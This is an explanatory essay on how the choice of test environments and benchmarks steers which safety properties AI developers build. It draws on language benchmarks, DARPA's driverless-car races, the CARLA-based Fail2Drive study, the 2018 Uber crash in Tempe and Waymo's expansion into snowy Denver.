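# How the choice of test environments steers which AI safety properties get developed

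## How can the choice of a test environment steer safety work?

AI developers judge their systems by testing them under particular conditions. A self-driving car can have years of good driving in Phoenix, Arizona, where the roads are nearly always dry, and no record in a Denver snowstorm. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reported that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, would open its Denver service to selected riders on 1 September 2026. Ten months earlier, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) said that the system already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that the company was still working towards snowier winter weather.

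A system's test environment is the set of conditions in which people evaluate it, including the place, weather, tasks, tools, languages, users, and any opponents who try to make it fail. Deployment is use by real users. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of deployment and those of training or testing, as when a self-driving car tested in sunny Phoenix is used in snowy Denver. Hard conditions are those a system may meet in deployment that are rarer or more difficult than what its developers usually test. A safety property is a specific way in which a system avoids harm, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the dark or, for a language model, refusing to help with a crime.

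Much AI testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a classic benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to read a handwritten digit from a small grey image, and current methods get about 99.87% right. On its own, such a score estimates only how the model will do on further cases from the same population as the evaluation data. Even that estimate requires that the evaluation data had no influence on the model, were drawn independently from one fixed population, and are numerous enough. A claim about any other population, such as snowy roads when a driving model was tested on dry ones, needs extra assumptions that someone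 has to state and defend.

Hardly anyone disputes that a driving test without snow doesn't measure driving in snow. The stronger claim at issue here is that people work less on driving in snow because it doesn't count towards the score, and that nobody builds the safety property that would have protected someone there.

### Five routes from a test to a safety property

The most obvious way a test environment steers safety work is by favouring the methods that suit it. A sensor that helps only in fog seems useless on a clear-day course. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from language research. GLUE, a suite of eight English tasks, had become the usual way to evaluate new language models. Seven of the tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text to each other. That favours transformers, the network design behind today's language models,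 because a transformer can compare the pieces directly as it reads them. The paper suggests that with other, equally plausible tasks, the field might have put more work into a rival design, the convolutional network. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) points out that investment flows to the kinds of model that score well, which then score even better. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models, for example, would do on the same problems with the same resources.

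Funding, prizes and publications also go to work that scores well. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted shared datasets and held-out test data in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from the researchers it funded, partly so that its staff could tell whether a project was making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace modern benchmarking to that decision, and they report that beating the best existing score has since become the main way to justify a new algorithm. Peer reviewers add to the pressure by routinely objecting that a paper lacks results on some expected dataset. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them had used GLUE. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, adds that this favours laboratories with large computing budgets, and that simple ideas which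 need only a small, focused experiment may never be considered.

The choice of test environment affects which data developers collect. A fleet of test cars records only the roads it drives on. Tests also shape the data used to train language models, though less visibly. Developers filter web text before pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and they tend to keep whichever filter gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a project at Apple, avoided this trial and error by scoring web documents directly on their similarity to benchmark questions and keeping the highest-scoring ones. The researchers trained over 500 models to compare filters. Theirs matched a strong existing filter with roughly half the computing and improved results on nine of ten tasks. Models trained on data chosen to match the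 standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability.

Governments and customers use scores too. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that companies advertise their models with benchmark results and that users choose models by them. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report that safety scores appear in developers' own reports, in independent audits and, increasingly, in risk assessments under the EU's AI Act and the American NIST risk framework. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (the judging model with its instructions and threshold) and ran every combination of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. One benchmark's scorer rated 97% of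 the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Anyone who writes a pass mark into a contract or a regulation has to choose one combination, and developers then have a reason to work to that one.

A test steers safety work most directly when developers train a model on the test itself or on very similar tasks. Familiarity with a type of task can change the result even if the model hasn't copied any answers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two sets of mathematical problems ranked the same models quite differently, but the rankings largely agreed after the researchers let every model prepare for the task.

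### A small model of effort

The incentive is easier to see with a formula. Suppose a developer chooses its effort e so as to maximise

S = Σ w_c × p_c(e)

where the sum runs over conditions c, w_c is the weight of a condition in the test, and p_c(e) is the system's pass rate in that condition given the effort. A condition with w_c = 0 adds nothing to S, however well the system copes with it. Its pass rate can still rise, but only by spillover, when work on some other condition happens to help.

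This example uses invented numbers and two driving conditions, dry road and snow. The car starts out passing 70% of dry-road trials and 20% of snow trials, and the developer has ten months of engineering time. A month of dry-road work raises the dry-road pass rate by 2 percentage points and, by spillover, the snow pass rate by half a point. A month of snow work raises the snow pass rate by 4 points and leaves the dry-road rate unchanged.

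| Weight of snow in the test | Gain in S from a month of dry-road work | Gain in S from a month of snow work | Best use of the ten months | Final pass rates (dry / snow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | all dry-road work | 90% / 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | all dry-road work | 90% / 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 | all snow work | 70% / 60% |

A developer who faces the dry-only test does no snow work, even though it is twice as productive per month as dry-road work. Giving snow a weight of 0.2 in the test doesn't change this. At a weight of about 0.36, the developer switches entirely to snow work. The switch is this abrupt only because the model assumes straight-line returns; with diminishing returns, effort would shift gradually. The result also depends heavily on spillover. If each month of dry-road work added 3 points in snow instead of half a point, the car would reach 50% in snow even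 if the test left snow out, not far short of the 60% that direct work achieves.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version, adapted from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A benchmark's items have weights v. A lab divides its effort among activities, and a matrix A records how much each activity raises performance on each item. Costs rise with the square of effort, at rates given by a matrix C. The lab's best choice of effort is C⁻¹Aᵀv, which gives average performance Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. An entry of M is large when some low-cost activity raises performance on both of the items it connects. For an item with zero weight, average performance comes only from its connections to weighted items, which is spillover again.

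Their version also shows that equal weights need not produce equal effort, because a lab can raise its score more per dollar by working on the items that are cheap to improve. On a standard set of questions, Haupt and colleagues estimated a median cost of about $8,500 per unit of improvement for items that respond best to fine-tuning on example answers, against $250,000 for items that respond best to more pretraining. The estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current ones, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, if snow items cost much more to improve than sun items, a single snow item in a long list will attract little work.

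Noise makes matters worse for rare conditions. For a single item, the weight that Haupt and colleagues recommend is xw / (x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily it improves, s is the noise in its results and r is the lab's aversion to risk. A noisy item should get less weight than its importance alone would suggest, since a cautious lab wants more in return for working on it. Rare conditions produce few trials, and few trials make noisy scores. A designer who followed the formula would therefore mark snow down unless somebody paid for more snow trials. (In their own application the value w comes from a survey of what workers want from AI, and leaves safety out.)

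### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues set out to measure how much the choice of tasks can change which method looks best. They use the term "benchmark lottery" to mean that a method is recognised as superior only if it suits the tasks its field happens to have adopted and arrives at a good moment.

Their main case is SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, which also has eight tasks. They averaged the scores of 55 models over every possible subset of the tasks and ranked the models by each average. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

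The same pattern appeared outside language. When 32 models were tested on 19 image tasks, the best model depended on whether the tasks used ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, or scenes that test spatial structure. The rankings on some individual tasks correlated negatively with the ranking on the full suite, so models that ranked higher on those tasks tended, at least slightly, to rank lower overall. On a set of Atari games, the correlation between the ranking on a single game and the overall ranking averaged only about 0.49, where 1 would mean full agreement.

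All of these rankings were recomputed from existing scores. They show that a different test would have ranked a different model first, but not that researchers would then have built different models, which Dehghani and colleagues argue but do not measure. Many of the 55 language models were also variants of a single design, and models that perform almost equally change rank easily. Later results are consistent with this. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing the mix of questions shifted a model's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on average and changed ranks significantly in just over half of the comparisons, although the overall order of the leaderboard could stay similar. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's safety rankings, the safest model and two of the least safe stayed near the top and bottom under almost any combination of prompts and scorer, while one model from the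 middle moved across nine places.

So the mix of tasks seems to matter most among close competitors. For safety, though, a condition that appears in none of the tasks is probably more worrying, and reshuffling the eight tasks of SuperGLUE cannot reveal it.

### What else could explain the pattern

If a field tests its systems in easy conditions and they turn out to be weak in hard ones, the tests may not be the cause.

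People may have picked the test because it matched what they already wanted to build. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that choosing and weighting tasks always expresses a view about which abilities are worth encouraging. HELM, a later test suite for language models, included the detection of toxic text, which SuperGLUE had left out, and its designers openly presented this as a choice of values. Dehghani and colleagues describe a less principled version in recommender systems and reinforcement learning (training by reward), where researchers have enough freedom to fit the benchmark to the model. If developers choose tests to fit goals they already have, replacing a test will achieve little, because they will find another that suits them. The best evidence against this explanation would be a case where outsiders changed a test at a time the developers did not choose, and the newly tested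 property then improved while similar untested properties did not.

Developers may also start with easy conditions simply because the technology is young. Testing a car in a blizzard is of little use if it cannot yet stop reliably in sunshine, and Waymo presents its work on snow as the next application of a method that it had already used for rain and fog. If this explanation is right, the neglect of hard conditions is temporary. Timing could help to separate the two explanations. If the technology is just young, work on hard conditions might begin once the easy ones are nearly solved. Otherwise, it might wait until a regulator, a customer or a new market requires it. A move into a snowy city fits both explanations, since a company would be unlikely to plan one before its cars could manage sunny cities.

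The remaining possibility is that skills transfer anyway, which in the model means that spillover is large. Apple's results support this. The researchers chose training text to match 39 benchmarks, none of which were among the ten they later used for evaluation, and the resulting models still equalled or beat models trained with existing filters on those ten. But skills do not always transfer. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* followed the same software developers as they upgraded to Anthropic's Fable 5, which had better coding scores than their previous model, and the gains did not show up in the work they merged into their projects. Part of the reason may be that the developers kept giving it tasks that the older model could already do.

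Both of those studies concern capability. On safety, Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. This could mean that models become safer as a by-product of becoming more capable. It could equally mean that those benchmarks mostly measure capability, in which case a rising score gives no information about the safety properties they leave out.

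## What did the DARPA races ask of self-driving cars, and what did they leave out?

DARPA ran three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. The agency set the conditions and decided when to change them, and several teams published detailed accounts of what they built and why. The races are therefore an unusually well-documented case of a test shaping a young technology.

The races served a military goal: Congress wanted a third of the US military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) recounts that DARPA offered prizes instead of conventional research funding, partly to draw new people into robotics. Chris Urmson was director of technology for the Carnegie Mellon team that won the 2007 race.

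### Two races in the desert

DARPA's *Rules* for the first race offered $1 million to the team with the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. The route was to run between Los Angeles and Las Vegas over roads, trails and open ground, with ditches, rocks and water, but an ordinary four-wheel-drive pick-up would be able to handle all of it. Teams would receive the route only two hours before the start, as a list of GPS points marking out a corridor as narrow as ten feet in places. A vehicle that left the corridor would be disqualified. The *Rules* also warned that dust or smoke might slow down any vehicle that relied on cameras alone.

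DARPA's rules required every vehicle to be able to avoid any obstacle, moving or still. But DARPA planned to clear outside traffic from the route and kept a remote emergency stop for each vehicle, and Urmson and colleagues say that the course was to have no moving obstacles. So although the rules required vehicles to be able to avoid a person who steps into the road, that ability had almost no effect on the result.

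None of the 15 vehicles that started DARPA's race in March 2004 finished it. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, covering 7.36 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran a similar race in October 2005. *Robots in the Desert*, written by the president of the computing society ACM for *Communications of the ACM*, reports that all but one of the 23 finalists went further than Sandstorm had in 2004.

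### The city race

DARPA (2006) then announced a race through a mock city, where vehicles would carry out simulated supply missions while obeying traffic laws. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said the 2005 result had shown that the field was ready for city driving. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that DARPA had deliberately made the contest much more complex by adding streets and moving traffic.

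The race took place in November 2007 on a former air force base in Victorville, California. To qualify, vehicles had to merge into dense traffic, steer past parked cars, take their turn at four-way stops and find a way around blocked roads. In the final, the 11 remaining robots shared the streets with 30 Ford Tauruses driven by professionals. DARPA gave each team a map of the roads in advance but withheld the list of checkpoints until five minutes before the team's start.

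| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles announced, about 52 driven, on closed streets |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Finishers | 0 of 15 | 5 of 23, four of them within ten hours | 6 of 11, three of them without human help |
| Winner | none | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 53 min | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), 4 h 10 min |
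| What the course demanded | staying in a corridor over rough ground, avoiding fixed obstacles | the same | traffic rules, merging, junctions, parking, blocked roads |
| What it left out | moving obstacles | moving obstacles | pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather, traffic jams, hostile drivers |

Officials judged the 2007 vehicles by the California Driver Handbook, but the course left much of it untested. The Nuit Blanche blog post *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists the headings of DARPA's evaluation criteria. Those for basic navigation and basic traffic include speed limits, stop lines, following distance and queueing, but not pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or weather. Urmson and colleagues later wrote that the race had "no pedestrians, no traffic lights, no adversarial drivers", and no bumper-to-bumper traffic. They don't mention cyclists,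 but DARPA described the traffic as robots and cars. The weather was fine and clear on the day of the final.

### What the teams built

Boss carried 17 sensors. The main one was a spinning lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) explain that they relied mostly on lasers and radar partly because those were the team's strengths. They also believed that direct measurements of distance and speed would matter more in this race than camera images, which hold more information but are harder to interpret. The course had no traffic lights, so the car had less need to see colour.

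DARPA's map also changed the problem. Several teams found that they only had to locate the car on a road whose shape they already knew, rather than work out that shape from sensor data. Boss's planning software had three layers. The top layer chose the route, the middle one decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction, and the bottom one picked a path that avoided obstacles. At a four-way stop, the software drew a zone behind each stop line, recorded when a car's front bumper entered it, and gave way to cars that had arrived earlier.

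The software classified the objects around it much more crudely. Boss counted an object as a vehicle if it had recently moved and was in a lane or a car park, so Boss would wait just as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

MIT's car, Talos, went further in this direction. Its team first tried to recognise cars by their size, but this produced too many errors, so they sorted objects only into moving and static. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues report in *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened* that Talos treated anything slower than 3 metres per second as static. In the final, Cornell's robot pulled forward at about 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Talos treated it as a fixed object and tried to drive round it, and the two collided. Talos would also have treated a pedestrian as static, and would have tried to steer around the person without predicting where they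 would step next.

The same crash is direct evidence that a test can make behaviour worse. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into their lane quickly, because one of the qualifying courses had heavy oncoming traffic between concrete barriers. The collision happened on a one-way road, but both cars still squeezed towards the lane, and Fletcher and colleagues count this among the causes.

### What the score could not register

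In 2007, DARPA gave time penalties for dangerous driving and could remove a vehicle for an unsafe manoeuvre. But DARPA staff in a chase car followed every robot and could pause it by radio, so they provided part of the safety. The robots also didn't need to hand control back to a human driver, since nobody sat in them.

A race of this length also says very little about rare failures. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, worked this out roughly for the finalists, of which their own Ford-led team was one. If failures come at random at a rate of α per mile, the chance of driving x miles without one is

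P = e^(−αx)

Six of the 11 finalists completed a nominal 60 miles, which gives a failure rate per mile of α = −ln(6/11) / 60, or about one failure per 100 miles. The 2005 race gives almost the same figure. American drivers at the time covered about 69 million miles per death, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because a robot can fail a race without killing anyone, for example by getting stuck in a car park. A race this short also can't distinguish well between very reliable cars. By the same formula, a car that failed once in 10,000 miles would complete 60 miles 99.4% of the time, and a car that failed once in a million miles would do so 99.99% of the time. A team would therefore gain almost nothing in the race from this hundredfold improvement in reliability.

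One entrant's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* (2007) put meeting all of DARPA's evaluation criteria first among its goals. Carnegie Mellon wrote a playbook of more than 250 driving situations and repeatedly tested its car, Boss, against it. Urmson and colleagues later warned that with such a list "it is too easy to 'teach to the test'" and end up with a car that copes badly with a varied world. They had tried to limit the problem with unscripted sessions in which other drivers drove as they liked around Boss.

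### Was it right to leave so much out?

There is a good case for leaving pedestrians and traffic lights out of the races. In 2004 the best vehicle completed only about 5% of a desert course with no traffic. Adding pedestrians and traffic lights would have endangered people without teaching DARPA anything more, since no vehicle would have finished that course either. Keeping the contest winnable produced five finishers 19 months later, and DARPA responded by making the next one harder.

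Some of the work was also useful beyond the race. Urmson and colleagues thought Boss's way of representing roads and obstacles would suit self-driving cars in general, and they had already begun adapting its methods for mining trucks. McBride and colleagues expected research on autonomous vehicles to improve driver-assistance features such as automatic braking, lane keeping and pedestrian detection. The races never scored pedestrian detection, so improving it would be a spillover, but in 2008 this was a forecast.

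The move from desert to city also comes close to providing evidence that could separate the test's influence from the developers' own plans. DARPA, rather than the developers, changed the test, and within about 18 months of the announcement several teams had cars that could merge and take turns at junctions. McBride and colleagues, for instance, set out to replace software that mostly reacted to its surroundings with software that planned a path through a detailed map of obstacles. Neither Boss nor Talos gained a comparable ability to recognise pedestrians. The evidence is incomplete, because nobody measured how the vehicles handled pedestrians before and after the change. DARPA had also offered some teams up to $1 million in development money, so the prize was not the only incentive.

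This defence of narrow contests works only if somebody keeps making them harder. DARPA had already seen what can happen otherwise in its Autonomous Land Vehicle project of the 1980s. According to *Challenges as catalysts* (Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske, 2024), the pressure to stage public demonstrations came to outweigh the work of combining vision and planning in one system. DARPA ended the project in 1988 amid complaints that it had become "demo-driven".

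After 2007, according to Hind and colleagues, DARPA's large contests gave way to smaller ones run by companies and research centres. They date the change to 2009, when Google started its self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team in 2005. Thrun had also helped develop FastSLAM, a method by which a robot maps its surroundings while working out its own position. The ACM's president called it critical to the success of Stanley, the Stanford team's car. Google's project became Waymo, which began holding yearly contests in 2020. Outside teams compete on specific problems in perception and prediction, using data that Waymo's vehicles have recorded. Hind and colleagues call such contests an "organising principle" of AI development because they bring together data, computing power and skilled labour. The contests also give the company that supplies the data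 considerable influence over which driving conditions outside researchers study.

### Elephants and painted walls

Much academic research on driving now uses a free simulator called CARLA. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) argues that CARLA's main benchmarks can't show whether a model copes with anything new, because researchers typically train models on the same scenarios they use for testing. Landymore's *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos* quotes Andreas Geiger as saying, "What looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization." DARPA's races were a better test of this, since the teams knew what kinds of situation to expect but had never driven the course.

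Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of short routes, averaging about 219 metres. One route in each pair is a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same location and traffic but includes one targeted change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an unfamiliar object blocking the lane. The drop in score from the first route to the second measures the effect of that change. The changes cover 17 new classes of scenario.

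The researchers tested seven models that had learnt to drive from data. Their average success rate was about 63% on the familiar routes and 48% on the changed ones. The relative drop, calculated for each model and then averaged, was 22.8%. The table shows the four strongest models and a hand-written program that the researchers used to check that the routes were drivable.

| System | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
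|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Hand-written program | exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Among the learned models, PlanT 2.0 performed best on familiar routes, but TransFuser++ performed best on the changed ones. Comparing them with the hand-written program isn't fair, because the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenarios.

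The size of the drop depended heavily on what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined success rate and driving quality into a single score. For these four models, it fell by 7.2% when the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. It fell by 53.6% when the situation called for behaviour that the training data rarely showed, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. When a wall stood across the road, in most cases with a picture of a road on it, all four models, including TransFuser++, which has a lidar, went from nearly perfect scores to zero. When a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and the text it generated to explain its driving often referred to a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

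PlanT 2.0 is the clearest example of how a narrow set of scenarios can limit what a model learns. It drove around standard roadworks perfectly. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road, its score fell from 100 to zero, even though the simulator still gave it the sign's exact position. It had apparently learnt to change lanes for cones, but not to avoid obstacles in general.

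These are academic models in a simulator, and the researchers picked scenarios that seemed likely to expose weaknesses, so the 22.8% figure is not an estimate of how often commercial cars would fail on real streets. It also doesn't prove that CARLA's benchmarks caused the weaknesses, since learned models often do worse in situations that were absent from their training. It does show that those benchmarks gave researchers little reason to notice the weaknesses. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios, but developers can still read the list of 17 classes and prepare similar scenarios. If scores then rise, researchers will need another set of unfamiliar obstacles to find out whether the models have learnt to avoid obstacles in general.

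## Why did driverless taxis start in sunny cities, and how do they cope with snow and floods?

Driverless taxis began in cities with mild winters. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by American insurers. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025) describes the choice of warmer, drier cities as a deliberate strategy. Self-driving cars, like people, do best on dry roads with good visibility. Snow covers lane markings, hides parts of stop signs and sticks to the sensors.

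### Was it the weather or the law?

Arizona also had very few rules for automated cars. The governor's order of August 2015 let companies run them on public roads with or without anyone inside. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in the Phoenix suburb of Tempe, notes that the order's only requirement for how the cars ran was that somebody, in the car or elsewhere, direct its movement if necessary. Companies didn't have to apply for permission.

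California had required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014. To test with a person at the wheel, a company had to train its operators, try the system in controlled conditions first and report its crashes. In December 2016 Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. The state revoked the cars' registrations about a week later, and Uber sent them to Arizona. Weather can't explain that move, since San Francisco doesn't get snow either. Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh, which has snowy winters, when Pennsylvania had no guidance for such tests.

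Waymo's choices look different, because it went to San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have mild weather but strict rules. In early 2019 it was the only company with a Californian permit to test with nobody in the car. So the law seems to have mattered more to Uber and the weather more to Waymo, though both had other reasons too. Uber's self-driving division was based in Pittsburgh, and a taxi company like Waymo needs large cities with many passengers. If so, a snowy state that relaxed its rules might have attracted Uber's test cars, but probably not Waymo's taxis.

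California's rules required companies to report each year how often a human or the system itself disengaged the automation. The NTSB cites Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, and his co-author Beth Osyk, who argue that this requirement can make cautious developers look worse. A developer can lower its count by letting the system carry on in riskier situations, while a cautious developer whose system hands over early will report more disengagements.

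### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The road was dry and had street lighting. The weather was close to ideal for driving, and the difficulty was a pedestrian who was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, hours and weather in which its developer intends it to work. Uber limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph, kept them off highways and ruled out heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. The software enforced only the geographical limit: it could not be engaged away from routes that Uber had already mapped. The human operator was responsible for stopping the test when the weather turned bad.

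The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, early enough to stop. The NTSB reconstructed how the software then classified her.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
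| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its category and recent positions. It discarded those positions whenever the category changed, so it repeatedly registered a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. It also treated every unknown object as static, much as MIT's race car had treated anything slow in 2007.

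Recognising her as a pedestrian might not have been enough. Uber's software gave each type of road user a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane, but it gave none to pedestrians not near a crosswalk. It could still work out from a pedestrian's speed that they were crossing, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case.

When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. By then, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up about a second before impact. Uber had also switched off the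 Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's impairment, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

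Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. But Uber had not designed its software to expect such pedestrians. A plausible explanation, though not one that the NTSB offers, is that attentive operators had been dealing with these pedestrians all along, so the gap in the software had caused Uber few problems. The site was also undemanding. On one day in June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch, where about 16,800 vehicles a day drove north.

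Uber fixed its software quickly once it had to. By September 2018 the software could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and it kept an object's history when its category changed. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber returned to public roads that December, but drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. Arizona suspended Uber's tests but had not changed its rules when the NTSB reported in November 2019, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

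### Following Waymo into the snow

Waymo tested in snow for years before it offered rides in it, at sites including Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. In October 2025 Waymo said it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, while its new sixth-generation system drew on more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's work on weather, told Hawkins that snow often makes up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and that rarer kinds of snow make up only a fraction of a percent.

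To make up for this, Waymo runs simulations all year and uses closed courses where it can test its cars as they lose grip on ice. One simulation recreated the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans, which Waymo describes as a once-in-a-century event.

The sixth-generation system also adds small wipers to clear snow from the roof lidar and stronger heaters to defrost the sensors. Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* reports that Waymo wrote new radar software to track objects through rain and snow, and redesigned the lidar to work better in bad weather. The driving software tries to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and slows the car when it detects less grip. A car that finds a slippery patch sends the location to the others in the city.

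None of this equipment would have improved Waymo's results in Phoenix much. Hawkins reports that Waymo's weather specialist told a company-wide meeting that the cars would need to handle snow if Waymo wanted to enter new cities and markets. That suggests Waymo did the work in order to expand. But Waymo had been logging miles in snow long before then, and its fifth-generation system could already drive in light snow, so the technology was also maturing in the ordinary way.

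Denver was expected to give Waymo's cars a proper winter, but after they arrived in September 2025, the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. Waymo had planned to open to the public there early in 2026. Its spokesperson, Sandy Karp, told Westword that the lack of snow didn't matter much because the whole fleet benefits from what any one car learns, including in Minneapolis snowstorms.

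The claim that skills carry over from one place to another is more convincing for some skills than for others. A car that has learnt to see through falling snow in Michigan can presumably do so in Colorado. Local practice matters more for knowing where to pick people up when snowbanks line the street, how to charge cars in freezing temperatures and how to fit in with each region's road clearing, all of which Karp said Waymo was still working out.

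Waymo then widened its Denver tests in stages. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the cars first mapped the streets, some with a paid person in the driver's seat. Then, for more than a month, they carried Waymo employees or drove empty. Prentzel reported that public rides began on 1 September 2026 in a 60-square-mile area covering most of the city but not the airport.

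Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. When Waymo launched in Denver, it did not say whether its cars would carry passengers while it snowed. There is little public evidence so far on how the cars handled the season's first snowfalls, and Waymo's published crash figures end in June, before the Denver service opened.

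### What Waymo's safety record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about three. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

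| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

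Waymo adjusts the crash rates for human drivers to account for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Its own crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does, which suggests that its driving transfers well between places with mild weather.

The figures cannot show whether the result transfers to snow. Waymo notes that these cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its data nor the human data include any. The human data also exclude freeways. The human rates cover the whole year, including storms, whereas Waymo's cars drive no miles while the service is suspended for bad weather. That gives Waymo a small advantage in the comparison, but probably not enough to account for a gap of 82%.

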